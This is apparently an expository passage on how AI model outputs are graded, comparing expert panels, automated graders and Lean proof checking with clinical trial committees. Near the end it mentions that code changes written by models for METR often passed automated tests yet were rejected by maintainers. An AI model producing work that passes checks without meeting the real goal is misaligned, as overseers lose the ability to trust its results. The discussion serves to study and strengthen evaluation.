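Evaluators can do much of the work before a model is ready to test, because they can reuse a charter, a trained panel and a set of known items from one model to the next. They generally need a new audit sample for each model, which means recurring work for developers who change models often. Automated graders shorten the work that remains. Dobi and colleagues estimate that Pinterest's system labels content about 15 times faster than a process using only human reviewers, with comparable quality. Pinterest compares the system's labels with majority votes of three people before relying on it for a new measure.

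AI developers could also wait for the graders. A drug company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has seen the results, but an AI developer usually chooses its own release date, so when a verdict comes late, it is partly because the developer decided not to wait. Late verdicts can still help in judging a method. METR's are useful for judging software tests, even though the models it studied are now old.

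### Graders who know less than the model, or ask one

Cardiologists on a committee judge events of a kind they treat themselves, whereas expert graders may have to judge work they could not have produced. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied about 85% of its GDPval comparisons with professionals, and expert graders come from the same occupations.

Suppose a model answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and an expert who answers 85% correctly rejects every answer that differs from their own. If their errors are unrelated, the expert rejects 18.5% of the model's answers, and about 77% of those rejections are mistakes. The model would score 81.5%, and even a model that made no errors would score only 85%.

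There is little direct evidence that graders miss faults because they know less than the model. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts agreed only weakly with a panel of strong models about the plans (kappa 0.30). The researchers found the experts lenient, because they tended to give credit when a plan met a requirement imperfectly. But the study can't show whether the experts or the models judged the plans better.

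Judging an answer can be easier than producing one, especially when experts have a reference answer, the original sources and narrow questions. Evaluators can test whether these aids are enough by including answers already known to be good or bad that are as hard to judge as the model's own work. If the experts can't tell the good ones from the bad, their verdicts on the model shouldn't count for much.

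Graders may also get help from AI, which some projects openly provide. For example, language models wrote the rubrics for the research plans, and the experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. Undisclosed help is harder to study, and its prevalence among expert graders is unclear.

Experts who secretly copy an automated grader's verdicts could seriously distort an audit. In the earlier example, the grader's pass rate was nine points higher than the experts'. If the experts had copied its verdicts on a random 30% of the audit sample, the gap would have appeared to be only 6.3 points, and the corrected pass rate would have been 63.7% instead of 61%. The copying would also have made the grader look more reliable.

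Evaluators could ask experts to record a verdict before consulting any AI system, and watch some of the experts work. They could also include items that popular models are known to get wrong, and check whether the experts make the same mistakes. Trials will need similar precautions if committees begin to use language models such as those in Auto-MACE.

### Outputs that a computer can check

Trials don't need a committee to adjudicate death from any cause, and a computer can check some AI outputs without an expert judging their quality. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on.

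About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, and Lean would not have accepted a proof that relied on the faulty step. These withdrawals don't give an error rate for the rest of the roughly 400 papers without code, because they include only errors that somebody noticed.

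Lean confirms that the statement in the code is true, but a person still has to check that it matches the paper's claim. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A version that doesn't exclude zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers settles a question open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem.

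An expert can usually read a theorem's statement far faster than its proof, but there are exceptions. In a recent computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines the 26 exceptional groups. Running the check can also require the developer's help. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author could compile it only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores.

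Most outputs that experts grade can't be checked mechanically the way Lean checks a proof, and a mechanical check may cover only part of what matters. Counting deaths from any cause misses the strokes that patients survive, and the maintainers who reviewed code changes for METR rejected many that had passed automated tests. Developers can still let a program check what it can, then have experts judge whether it checked the right thing and grade the qualities it can't assess.
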